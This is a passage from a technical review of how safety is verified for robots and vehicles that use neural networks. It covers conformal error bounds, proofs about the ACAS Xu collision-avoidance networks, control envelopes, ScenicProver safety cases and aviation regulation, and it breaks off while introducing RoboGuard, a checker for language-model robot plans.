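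The review also found that many safety guarantees depend on where the system starts. The racing car's reachability calculation covers every starting point in the box, but the 5% is an average over starting points drawn at random. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calibrated reachable sets directly on recorded states from a simulated system with five state variables. The sets contained 98.2% of new runs under the same conditions, but only 62.1% when every run started at a corner of the permitted starting region. This experiment did not involve perception, but the racing car could exceed the 5% in the same way if an operator always started it where its network does worst.

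The 95% is an average over possible recordings as well. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 scores, there is a 43.6% chance that the bound covers fewer than 95% of new runs. More recordings make the shortfall smaller. With a single bound from 1,500 runs, the true share would usually lie within about one percentage point of 95%. Engineers who want confidence in the particular bound they have computed can choose a higher score, roughly the 60th largest instead of the 75th. Li and colleagues recommend stating both probabilities:

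P(P(the guarantee holds in a new run) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns the new run, and the outer one concerns the recordings. The racing-car result gives only α.

### Reflections, wear and other changes

Real laser scanners produce errors that a simple simulation leaves out. For example, when a shiny surface reflects a laser ray away, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues tested 12 neural networks that steered a real car directly from the scans, with ten runs each, in a hallway with the same dimensions as their model. With most of the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, compared with 76 when the surfaces were uncovered.

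The newer car has a different perception system, so its crash rate could be quite different. But if its recorded runs contain no reflections, its bounds don't account for the errors that reflections cause. Engineers would have to record runs in the actual hallway while separately measuring the car's true position, and repeat the work if someone installed a glass door.

Another option is to widen the bound in advance. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces a conformal bound C with C + Δ(r), where r limits how far the new distribution of scores may differ from the old one. The team simulated a vehicle that has to avoid two others in a corridor, with a target of 90%. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, bounds from the old conditions led to frequent safety violations. The widened bounds met the target in all ten changed environments. However,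 the guarantee depends on r, which the team estimated using data from the new environments or similar ones, so they could not have estimated it for a type of fault that had never occurred.

Some changes are also gradual. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour among the reasons conformal guarantees do not strictly hold for robots in service. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) points out that a guarantee may also fail if other agents react to the robot in ways that alter the data. In a race, for example, the other drivers would respond to how the car drives.

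### Many runs and the remaining 5%

Even when conditions stay the same, the chance of exceeding the bounds at least once grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of exceeding them and the runs are independent, the chance that the bounds hold in every run is 60% over ten runs (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% over 100. An hour of driving is as long as 720 of these five-second runs.

On a longer drive, the car enters the second corner wherever it left the first, so the guarantee for one run does not automatically extend to several. To extend it, engineers would have to prove that the car leaves each corner inside a suitable starting box for the next, and record runs that start the way the car really arrives there. The lane-keeping car's invariant avoided this problem because it covered any number of steps, provided the network always met its contract.

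A smaller α requires many more recordings. The formula gives a finite bound only if (N + 1)α is at least 1, so a risk of one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs, and dividing α among several regions multiplies that number. With 1,000 runs and nine regions, the racing car's data could support at most about 99.1% confidence, even if every run passed through every region.

The true crash rate may be much lower than 5%, because a perception error can exceed its bound without causing a crash. Geng and colleagues report how often the errors stayed within the bounds, but not how often the car crashed. If none of the 2,000 test runs ended in a crash, that result alone would support 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such runs do, which is a much stronger claim about safety than the one from the reachability calculation.

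The calculation still provides information that counting crashes does not. It covers every combination of errors within the bounds, including those that never occurred in the recordings, and it shows where the car comes closest to a wall. Engineers can use this to compare designs or decide where perception most needs improvement.

For a robot that could injure someone, a guarantee that allows failure in one run in 20 is far too weak on its own. Adding an emergency stop that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce the combined figure to one in 20,000, but only if the two failures were independent, so the stop could not rely on the same laser scanner.

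## Small networks that steer or advise: proving the learned component directly

When a learned component has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning such as a distance or a speed, engineers can put the network itself into the model. In the Mountain Car experiment, for example, the reachability tool could use the exact function computed by the small network that chose the thrust, instead of error bounds from recorded runs. Researchers have studied networks of this kind most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

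ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to an aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of over 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction in which it lies, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

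### A network as a set of linear cases

Each of these networks has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A neuron is active when its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its sum is negative and becomes zero. Once we know which neurons are active, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the output is a linear function of the inputs. Standard algorithms can quickly check whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

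Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. (The first author is Guy Katz, not the Katz whose team built the runway image generator.) Their equations are:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. A solver looks for a violation in each combination of active and inactive neurons:

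| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | y = x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | y = −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | y = 0 | No |

No combination allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. (Katz and colleagues say that the output of this network always equals its input, but their equations give |x|, so that is true only if x is not negative.)

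Two neurons give four combinations, but 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every network. Reluplex gets around most of the combinations by postponing the choice between active and inactive. It lets a neuron's input and output disagree for a while, then repairs the disagreement. For example, to find out whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y of at least 0.5, it does the following:

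1. All values start at 0. This makes y too small, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's output is 0.5 but its input is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which correctly gives h₂ = 0.

The values now satisfy all the constraints, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without considering the four combinations separately. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after five failed attempts at repair. The search also narrows the range of each value, which often rules out one of the two cases for a neuron. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

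### What Reluplex proved about the 45 networks

The team checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The times below are totals for each row and exclude runs that hit the time limit.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
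| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 |
| If the intruder is near and approaches from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
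| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |
| Three more properties about consistent advice in one region | 1 each | Proved | 83 |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing, but Reluplex was still a large improvement on general-purpose solvers. Two well-known solvers solved none of eight much simpler problems about two of the networks within four hours, while Reluplex solved seven of them in under ten seconds each.

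The developers accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The other failure was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The word "proved" is slightly too strong, because Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

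### Searching backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties guarantees that the two aircraft miss each other. Each concerns a single advisory, and an aircraft can receive a sensible advisory every second and still collide if a turn comes too late or the next advisory reverses it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. To make the task as easy as they could for the system, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

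They count it as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the last advisory. The coarsest division gave 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so this calculation is exact.
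3. Round the earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network really would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of these states, which puts them outside the system's range, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second. If no earlier states remain, the set is unreachable.

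Rounding the inputs makes the number of network runs finite. The method only runs the networks, so their size and type hardly matter. But the analysis applies to networks that receive rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replay each collision with the original networks. If the collision doesn't occur, they refine the grid and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that takes it back in front. Developers usually judge such systems by simulating many encounters with and without them and comparing the number of collisions. A system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

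In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. None of Reluplex's ten properties could have revealed it, because they don't compare advisories from successive seconds.

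Random simulation would have had trouble finding these cases. Random encounters at the same altitude led to an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million, compared with about one per 20 million when the altitude difference was changing. In 150 million encounters with a changing altitude difference, no aircraft faster than 343 feet per second collided with an intruder, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

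Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With this restriction, they proved the system safe in 32 minutes. The proof applies only if the real system also rounds its inputs, which would be easy to add. Rounding would also make the networks behave like a large lookup table, the kind they had replaced. A more serious limitation is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each will cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

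### A safe envelope and a network inside it

Bak and Tran had to analyse the networks and the aircraft's motion together. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) separate the two analyses. Engineers first prove the safety of a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state. They then prove that the network always outputs an allowed action.

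The first proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine programs with differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of α. For a car that follows another car, the statement to prove has this form:

safe start ⇒ [(choose an allowed acceleration; drive for at most T seconds)\*] gap > 0

The star means "repeated any number of times", so the proof covers a trip of any length. Like the proof for the lane-keeping car, it relies on an invariant.

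As a simplified example of an envelope, suppose the car is closing in on the one ahead at v = 10 metres per second and can brake at B = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2B = 10 metres to stop closing in, so a suitable invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/2B. If the car makes a decision every second, it may hold its speed only when the gap is over 20 metres, because it will close 10 metres before the next decision and may then need another 10 to brake. At 15 metres it has to brake. Always braking would also be safe, but a network can learn to choose among the allowed actions for comfort or economy.

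The second proof concerns only the network. For every state:

invariant(state) ⇒ allowed(state, the network's output)

This formula contains no motion or time, so a network verifier can check it. If it holds, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues transfers the safety of the envelope to the car with the network in it. Engineers can also use the formula for allowed actions in a run-time monitor, but the proof establishes safety before the car drives.

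Network verifiers generally accept only linear conditions, but the physics of braking and climbing includes nonlinear terms such as v². The team's tool approximates each curve with straight segments that err on the safe side, passes the resulting linear conditions to an existing verifier, and checks every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This check is manageable because the network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, so in each such region the exact formula involves only the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of neurons.

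### Results for climb and descent advisories

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks for a related system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. For the envelope, they used a rule that Platzer and other researchers had proved safe in earlier work. Each network has 270 neurons and handles the situation after one particular advisory. The team examined eight of them for intruders in level flight, over the full range of heights and speeds:

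| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
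| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

A network that leaves the envelope might still be harmless, because the envelope could be stricter than necessary, but the team also give examples of near-collisions. In one, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network's advice changes to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute or more, and six seconds later the aircraft is dangerously close to the intruder.

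The two "safe" results don't cover "clear of conflict", which both the team and the earlier work on the envelope left out. They also don't show that a whole flight is safe, even against a level intruder, because another network takes over as soon as the advisory changes, and the other six all have counterexamples. When the team let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

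A complete list of the input regions where a network is unsafe is more useful than a single counterexample, because developers can retrain the network on those regions or switch to a simpler controller there. Good average performance can't replace such a list. In one experiment, a network for steering a Zeppelin did very well in tests, but an attempt to prove it safe showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

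### A network as a process among state machines

In the examples so far, the network was the only software in the model. A robot usually runs other programs as well, and a property of the robot may depend on all of them. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock extend RoboChart to include neural networks in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*. RoboChart is a language in which engineers draw a robot's control software as a diagram of controllers and state machines. It translates each part of the diagram into CSP, the notation for message-passing programs that the Curiosity team used for its clients and servers.

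The extension adds a block for a trained network and translates it into CSP as well. Every neuron becomes a process that receives values from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights, sums them, applies the ReLU and passes on the result. These processes run in parallel, and the translation hides their internal messages, so the network has the same kind of interface as a state machine and can replace one.

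Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. In the original software, one state machine computes a correction from the error e in the robot's angle and a second value d, the change in that error:

correction = P × e + D × d

where P and D are constants. Attala and colleagues replace this state machine with a network that has two inputs and one output. A trained network rarely matches a formula exactly, so they define a weaker relation called conformance. The network must receive and send the same messages as the state machine, in an order the state machine allows, but its output values may differ by up to a tolerance ε.

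A proof in the theorem prover Isabelle shows that the original software sends both motors a speed equal to the angle times P if P is not zero, the other constants are zero, and the angle is within its limits. The same result holds for the new software if the network conforms to the state machine, except that the speeds may be slightly off.

Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, automated much of this and checked the network's conformance with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They divided the input range into 100 intervals and obtained a tolerance of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also corrected the condition that Marabou checks. If the correct outputs for an interval run from 0.50 to 0.60, the earlier condition accepts any network output between 0.415 and 0.685, including 0.42 where the correct output is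 0.60. The new condition accepts only outputs between 0.515 and 0.585, which are within 0.085 of every correct output in the interval.

The network in this example has one hidden neuron and one output neuron, and it replaces a formula that consists of two multiplications and an addition. It demonstrates the method but gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a useful network. The proved property also covers only the speeds that the software sends to the motors. It does not establish that the robot stays upright when every correction can be off by 8.5% of the scale. That depends on the closed loop, and the ACAS Xu networks show why it should not be assumed.

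### Why images remain harder

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen neural network verifiers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020. The field's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu. The size of network a verifier can handle depends mostly on how much of the input range it has to cover. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 neurons to be at the frontier for properties over the whole range. Verifiers that examine only a tiny region around one input have sometimes handled hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

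Writing down the property to be proved is a greater difficulty than the size of the network. With unlimited computing power, an engineer could check any linear property of an image network with ReLUs, but only after stating it. This is easy for ACAS Xu, where "the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft" becomes a range for each of five input numbers, and "not clear of conflict" becomes a comparison of output scores. For a pedestrian detector, the property would begin "if the image contains a pedestrian", and nobody knows how to express that as a condition on pixels. The same dark pixel value can come from a coat, a shadow or wet asphalt, and the condition would have to be true for a child half hidden by a parked car but false for a poster of a child. A formula that did this, and that a computer could evaluate, would itself be a better pedestrian detector than the network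 being verified.

Training a second network to decide which images contain pedestrians doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to verify the second network.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ whose correct label they know and prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image close to it:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ the network gives x and x₀ the same label

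where ‖x − x₀‖ measures how far the pixels differ. Katz and colleagues had already tested this kind of property on an ACAS Xu network. At one of their five test points, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs alters the advisory, and found a change of at most 0.05 that does.

For images, local robustness rules out some real faults, such as a detector losing a pedestrian because of slight sensor noise. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the side, many pixels change completely, and the new image is far outside the region that the proof covers. The proof also uses the network's own answer at x₀ as the reference, so if the network misses the pedestrian there, the proof shows only that it also misses her in every other image in that region.

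According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common way to try to cover everything the camera might see is to define a small region around each training image. They point out that training collections can contain hundreds of millions of items, far too many to write into a specification. In the verifiers' standard format, the robustness property for one small image already takes a couple of thousand lines. However many regions engineers define, the vehicle will keep meeting scenes outside all of them.

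Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the gap between what a system's specification describes and the numbers that enter the network. In ACAS Xu, a few lines of geometry connect the two, but the jump at 180 degrees probably contributed to a collision. For a camera, the gap includes the scene, the light and the lens. The taxiing studies avoided it by replacing the camera and network with measured error probabilities. Proofs about small networks avoid it by starting from the numbers that perception delivers and assuming they are right. This approach is not possible for a large learned controller that maps images directly to movements.

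## Emergency braking: combining proofs, tests and supplier guarantees

Engineers who verify a whole vehicle usually have several kinds of evidence, such as a proof about one program, tests of another, and a supplier's guarantee for a sensor. The inspection rover's engineers connected theirs only informally. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence into a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle meets its requirement, with a stated confidence.

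The main example is a simplified automatic emergency braking system, which has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The system has three distance sensors. The radar's supplier guarantees an error of at most 10 cm if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's supplier guarantees the same when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned component, has no guarantee. A filter takes the median of the three readings, and a controller uses it to set the throttle.

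### Components, contracts and evidence

An engineer declares a component by listing its inputs, outputs and internal state, along with anything it senses or changes in the world. The throttle controller, for example, receives a distance and a speed and returns a throttle value. A component's code can be any Python program, including one that runs a neural network. The tool can simulate every component, so it can test even a black box. If the code is simple, with arithmetic but no loops, the tool can also translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

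Each component gets a contract. For a safety filter that can override the throttle controller, it is roughly this, where −1 means full braking:

□(next distance ≤ danger distance + 0.1 ⇒ next throttle = −1)

The extra 0.1 metres allows for sensor error. The rover's contracts covered a single pass through the system, but this contract applies at every step of a drive, so a proof can cover the car's behaviour as the closed loop repeats.

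The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- **A proof.** If Lean accepts it, the contract holds with probability 1.
- **Tests.** The engineer describes a range of traffic situations in Scenic, a language for generating random scenes. The tool simulates a sample of them, counts the failures and calculates a lower limit on the probability of success.
- **An assumption.** The engineer enters a probability and a confidence, which may come from a supplier or from tests done elsewhere.

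### Adding up failure rates and doubts

Suppose 3,000 independent tests show no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make it smaller. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. In general, when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests at 95% confidence, or 6.9 divided by that number at 99.9% confidence. A limit of one in a million at 95% confidence requires 3 million tests without a failure. At seven seconds each, roughly the pace of the braking study, they would take about eight months.

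To combine components, the tool uses the union bound:

P(A or B fails) ≤ P(A fails) + P(B fails)

The limits on the components' failure rates add up to a limit on the total failure rate, even if the failures are related, for instance because rain affects both the camera and the brakes. The chances that the limits are wrong also add up. If ten components each pass 3,000 tests without a failure, each has a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, with up to a 5% chance that this limit is wrong. Their combined failure rate is then at most about 1%, but the guaranteed confidence in that total is only 50%. To have 95% confidence in the total, engineers need 99.5% confidence in each limit, which takes about 5,300 failure-free tests per component. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidences instead, because they assume that engineers gather each piece of evidence independently. For two limits at 99.9%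 confidence, both calculations give 99.8%.

A single unproved assumption can outweigh everything else in the sum. Consider a car that relies on its camera alone:

| Component | Evidence | Failure rate at most | Chance that this limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Proof | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes | 3,000 clean tests | 0.1% | 5% |
| Camera | Assumption | 0.1% | Unknown |

The total failure rate appears to be at most 0.2%, but if the camera actually fails in 5% of drives, the limit is 5.1%. A million more brake tests would lower it only to 5.0%. Similarly, if there is a one in five chance that the camera assumption is false, no further work on the brakes or controller can justify more than 80% confidence in the total. Such assumptions are easy to miss because, as Li and colleagues found in their review, researchers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks.

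### The braking study

In some conditions, the median filter lets Vin and colleagues avoid any assumption about the camera. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reads 20.05, the laser reads 19.95 and the camera reads 55. The median is 20.05. Whenever two of the three readings are within 10 cm of the truth, the median is too, whatever the third is. So if the car ahead is wide enough and the weather is dry, the suppliers' guarantees are enough to prove that the estimate is accurate.

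These conditions covered about a third of the simulated drives. The team spent the whole test budget of eight hours on the rest, and compared the result with eight hours of tests over all conditions:

| | All conditions tested | Supplier guarantees used |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated drives | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Drives with a distance error above 10 cm | 220 | 197 |
| Drives covered by the proof, without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
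| Distance accurate (lower limit) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Brakes respond as specified (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Car keeps its distance (lower limit) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the union bound. With the supplier guarantees, perception adds up to 4.41% to the failure rate and the brakes add up to 1%, so the success rate is at least 94.59%. The confidence is 99.8% in both columns. Vin and colleagues report that their method did better in 15 minutes than the other method did in eight hours.

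### Where the gain comes from

The weather and the width of the car ahead are known before a drive starts, so the tool can count a drive covered by the guarantee as a success without simulating it. This saves time and provides more data, which narrows the margin of error. It should not change the failure rate, because tests over all conditions also include these drives, which should succeed.

The printed counts do not fit this explanation. Outside the guaranteed conditions, 197 of 3,643 drives failed, or 5.4%. If drives within the guaranteed conditions never fail, the failure rate over all conditions should be 197/5,519, or 3.6%, and the first column should have about 128 failures. It has 220, far too many to be due to chance. Either the simulated radar and laser did not meet their guarantees, in which case the figure of 94.59% has no sound basis, or the two sets of drives differed in some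 other way.

With 128 failures, the first method would have given a limit of about 94.4% for the car, so nearly all of the three-point gain comes from this discrepancy. The 15-minute result also looks lucky. At the final failure rate, about six of the roughly 115 valid drives that fit into that time would fail, which gives a limit of only about 89%.

Neither column quite represents a test of the whole car, either. Both use the same proof about the controller and the same assumption about the brakes, and both count a distance error of 11 cm as a failure even if the car stays well back. A whole-car test would count a drive as a failure only if the car came too close. If that had happened in none of the 3,594 drives, that result alone would have given a limit of 99.8%.

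A second study, of a drone that must stay at least a metre from a wall and the floor, gives a cleaner comparison because the team did test the whole drone. In eight hours it completed 1,752 simulated flights without a failure, so the failure rate is at most 6.9/1,752, or 0.39%. With guarantees for the sensors and motors in good conditions, the team simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 as proved. This lowered the limit to 6.9/3,718, or 0.19%. The guarantees roughly halved the limit, but the team could have achieved about the same by running the simulator for 16 hours.

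Neither limit covers the difference between simulation and reality, which Vin and colleagues leave to future work. That difference is large for the braking system, because its simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, without using images or a neural network. The simulated radar reads too high when it fails and the laser reads too low, so if both fail, the median is the camera's reading. On a real road, the rain that disturbs the laser could also blur the camera's view. The contract also assumes that the car starts from rest and never exceeds 5.4, presumably in metres per second (about 12 mph).

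### A record of where each claim came from

The tool prints its result as a safety case. Each entry gives a component's guarantee, its assumptions, the probability and confidence, and the evidence, with the entries it depends on nested below. In outline, the braking system's safety case looks like this:

- The car keeps its distance (at least 94.59%), by a Lean proof from the contracts below.
  - The distance estimate is accurate (at least 95.59%).
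    - In guaranteed conditions: radar accurate (assumed), laser accurate (assumed), filter correct (proved).
    - In other conditions: 3,643 simulated drives.
  - The speedometer is exact (assumed).
  - The controller brakes when the car is too close (proved).
  - Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount (at least 99%, assumed).

The record shows that four of the seven pieces of evidence at the ends of the branches are assumptions. It also shows what to repeat after a change. If the developers retrain the camera's network, they have to rerun the simulated drives, but the proof about the controller still applies.

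Close reading of the safety case can also reveal mistakes. The printed contract for the median filter sets its output to

min(max(d₁, d₂), max(d₁, d₂), max(d₂, d₃))

The repeated term should be max(d₁, d₃). For readings of 20, 60 and 20 metres, the printed formula gives 60, although the median is 20. The proof for guaranteed conditions would still hold if the second reading came from the radar or the laser. In other conditions, one sensor that read too high could prevent the car from braking. This may be only a misprint, but Lean would not catch the same error in the code, because it checks the code against the formula rather than the definition of a median.

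The Lean proofs in the braking study took a long time to write by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks every step of the proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot cause a false statement to be accepted as proved.

### Generating evidence from design models

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate a different part of the work. They start with a safety case whose lowest claims still lack evidence. They usually draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, in which a broad goal such as "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" splits into narrower goals until each one can rest on a specific piece of evidence. Their method then has four steps:

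1. An engineer rewrites a requirement in restricted English, using fixed templates.
2. A program turns the sentence into a formal property.
3. A model checker or theorem prover checks the property against a RoboChart model of the robot's software.
4. Another program inserts the result into the safety case.

The templates replace the informal link between requirement and evidence that weakened the rover's verification. When the software model changes but the requirements don't, the tools can repeat the checks and update the safety case without human help. Yan and colleagues applied the method to a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller.

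The evidence concerns the RoboChart model, so engineers still have to show that the running program matches it. The model's states and transitions also do not show how often the camera's neural network misreads an image. Engineers could measure the network's error probabilities and add them to the model, as the TaxiNet team did, since the RoboChart method can also use PRISM. Alternatively, ScenicProver can test the network directly in simulation, provided the simulator produces realistic images.

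### What regulators ask for

The main document on learned components in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. According to Yan and colleagues, standards such as the older ISO 26262, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics, often require a safety case.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also issues technical guidance, and the 2024 edition covers machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight. A draft of the next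 edition, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. The rover's BDI agent would presumably count as symbolic AI.

Developers must define the conditions in which a learned component has to work as expected, and this definition also guides how they select and collect the data for developing it, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority might put to a developer. The methods in the earlier cases could answer several of them in part:

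| Question | Evidence that would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In which conditions must the component work? | The map of acceptable light for the landing aircraft | Conditions that nobody thought to vary |
| Are the data representative? | Separate error tables for bright and dark taxiways | Whether the list of conditions is complete |
| Does the model perform well on new data? | The racing car's error bounds from recorded runs | Runs under different conditions |
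| Is the model robust? | Proofs that small changes to an image don't alter the answer | Larger changes, such as a pedestrian taking a step |
| How does the evidence support the safety assessment? | Perception contracts, and a safety case like ScenicProver's | Whether the assumptions hold on the real machine |
| How will operators notice that performance has declined? | Run-time monitors, and fresh data to recheck the error tables | Errors that leave no trace in the robot's messages |

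The question about representative data is the hardest to answer with a proof, and most of the probabilities in the other rows depend on the answer. EASA made it one of three main topics of a research project on approving machine learning, along with robustness and performance on new data.

EASA also says that AI must not lower safety expectations. A limit of 94.59% would therefore be far too low for a critical function, no matter how well the safety case documented it.

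The agency is less strict about AI tools that help engineers. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. Lean checks the drone's AI-written proofs in this way, but engineers would still have to review the contracts that determine what the proofs establish.

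## Robots that take plans or movements from large learned models

The braking system's camera reports a single distance, which engineers can compare with the true one. Large learned models do much more of a robot's work than that. In some robots, a language model reads an instruction such as "find my lost computer" and proposes a plan, which is a list of commands that ordinary software carries out. In others, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

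A program can check a plan before the robot moves, because the plan is a short text in a known vocabulary. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements without a list of objects or a stated decision. Engineers therefore have no boundary between perception and decision where they could write a contract, and can only check the movements.

### Turning safety rules into formulas about a map

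Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, a program that checks a language model's plans. They tested it on a planner that uses the language model GPT-4o and has six commands. For example, `goto` drives the robot to a named region and `inspect` examines an object. While the robot drives, its mapping software builds a graph of the regions it can reach and the objects it has seen there. RoboGuard uses this map as follows:

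1. Before the mission, a designer writes safety rules in plain English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
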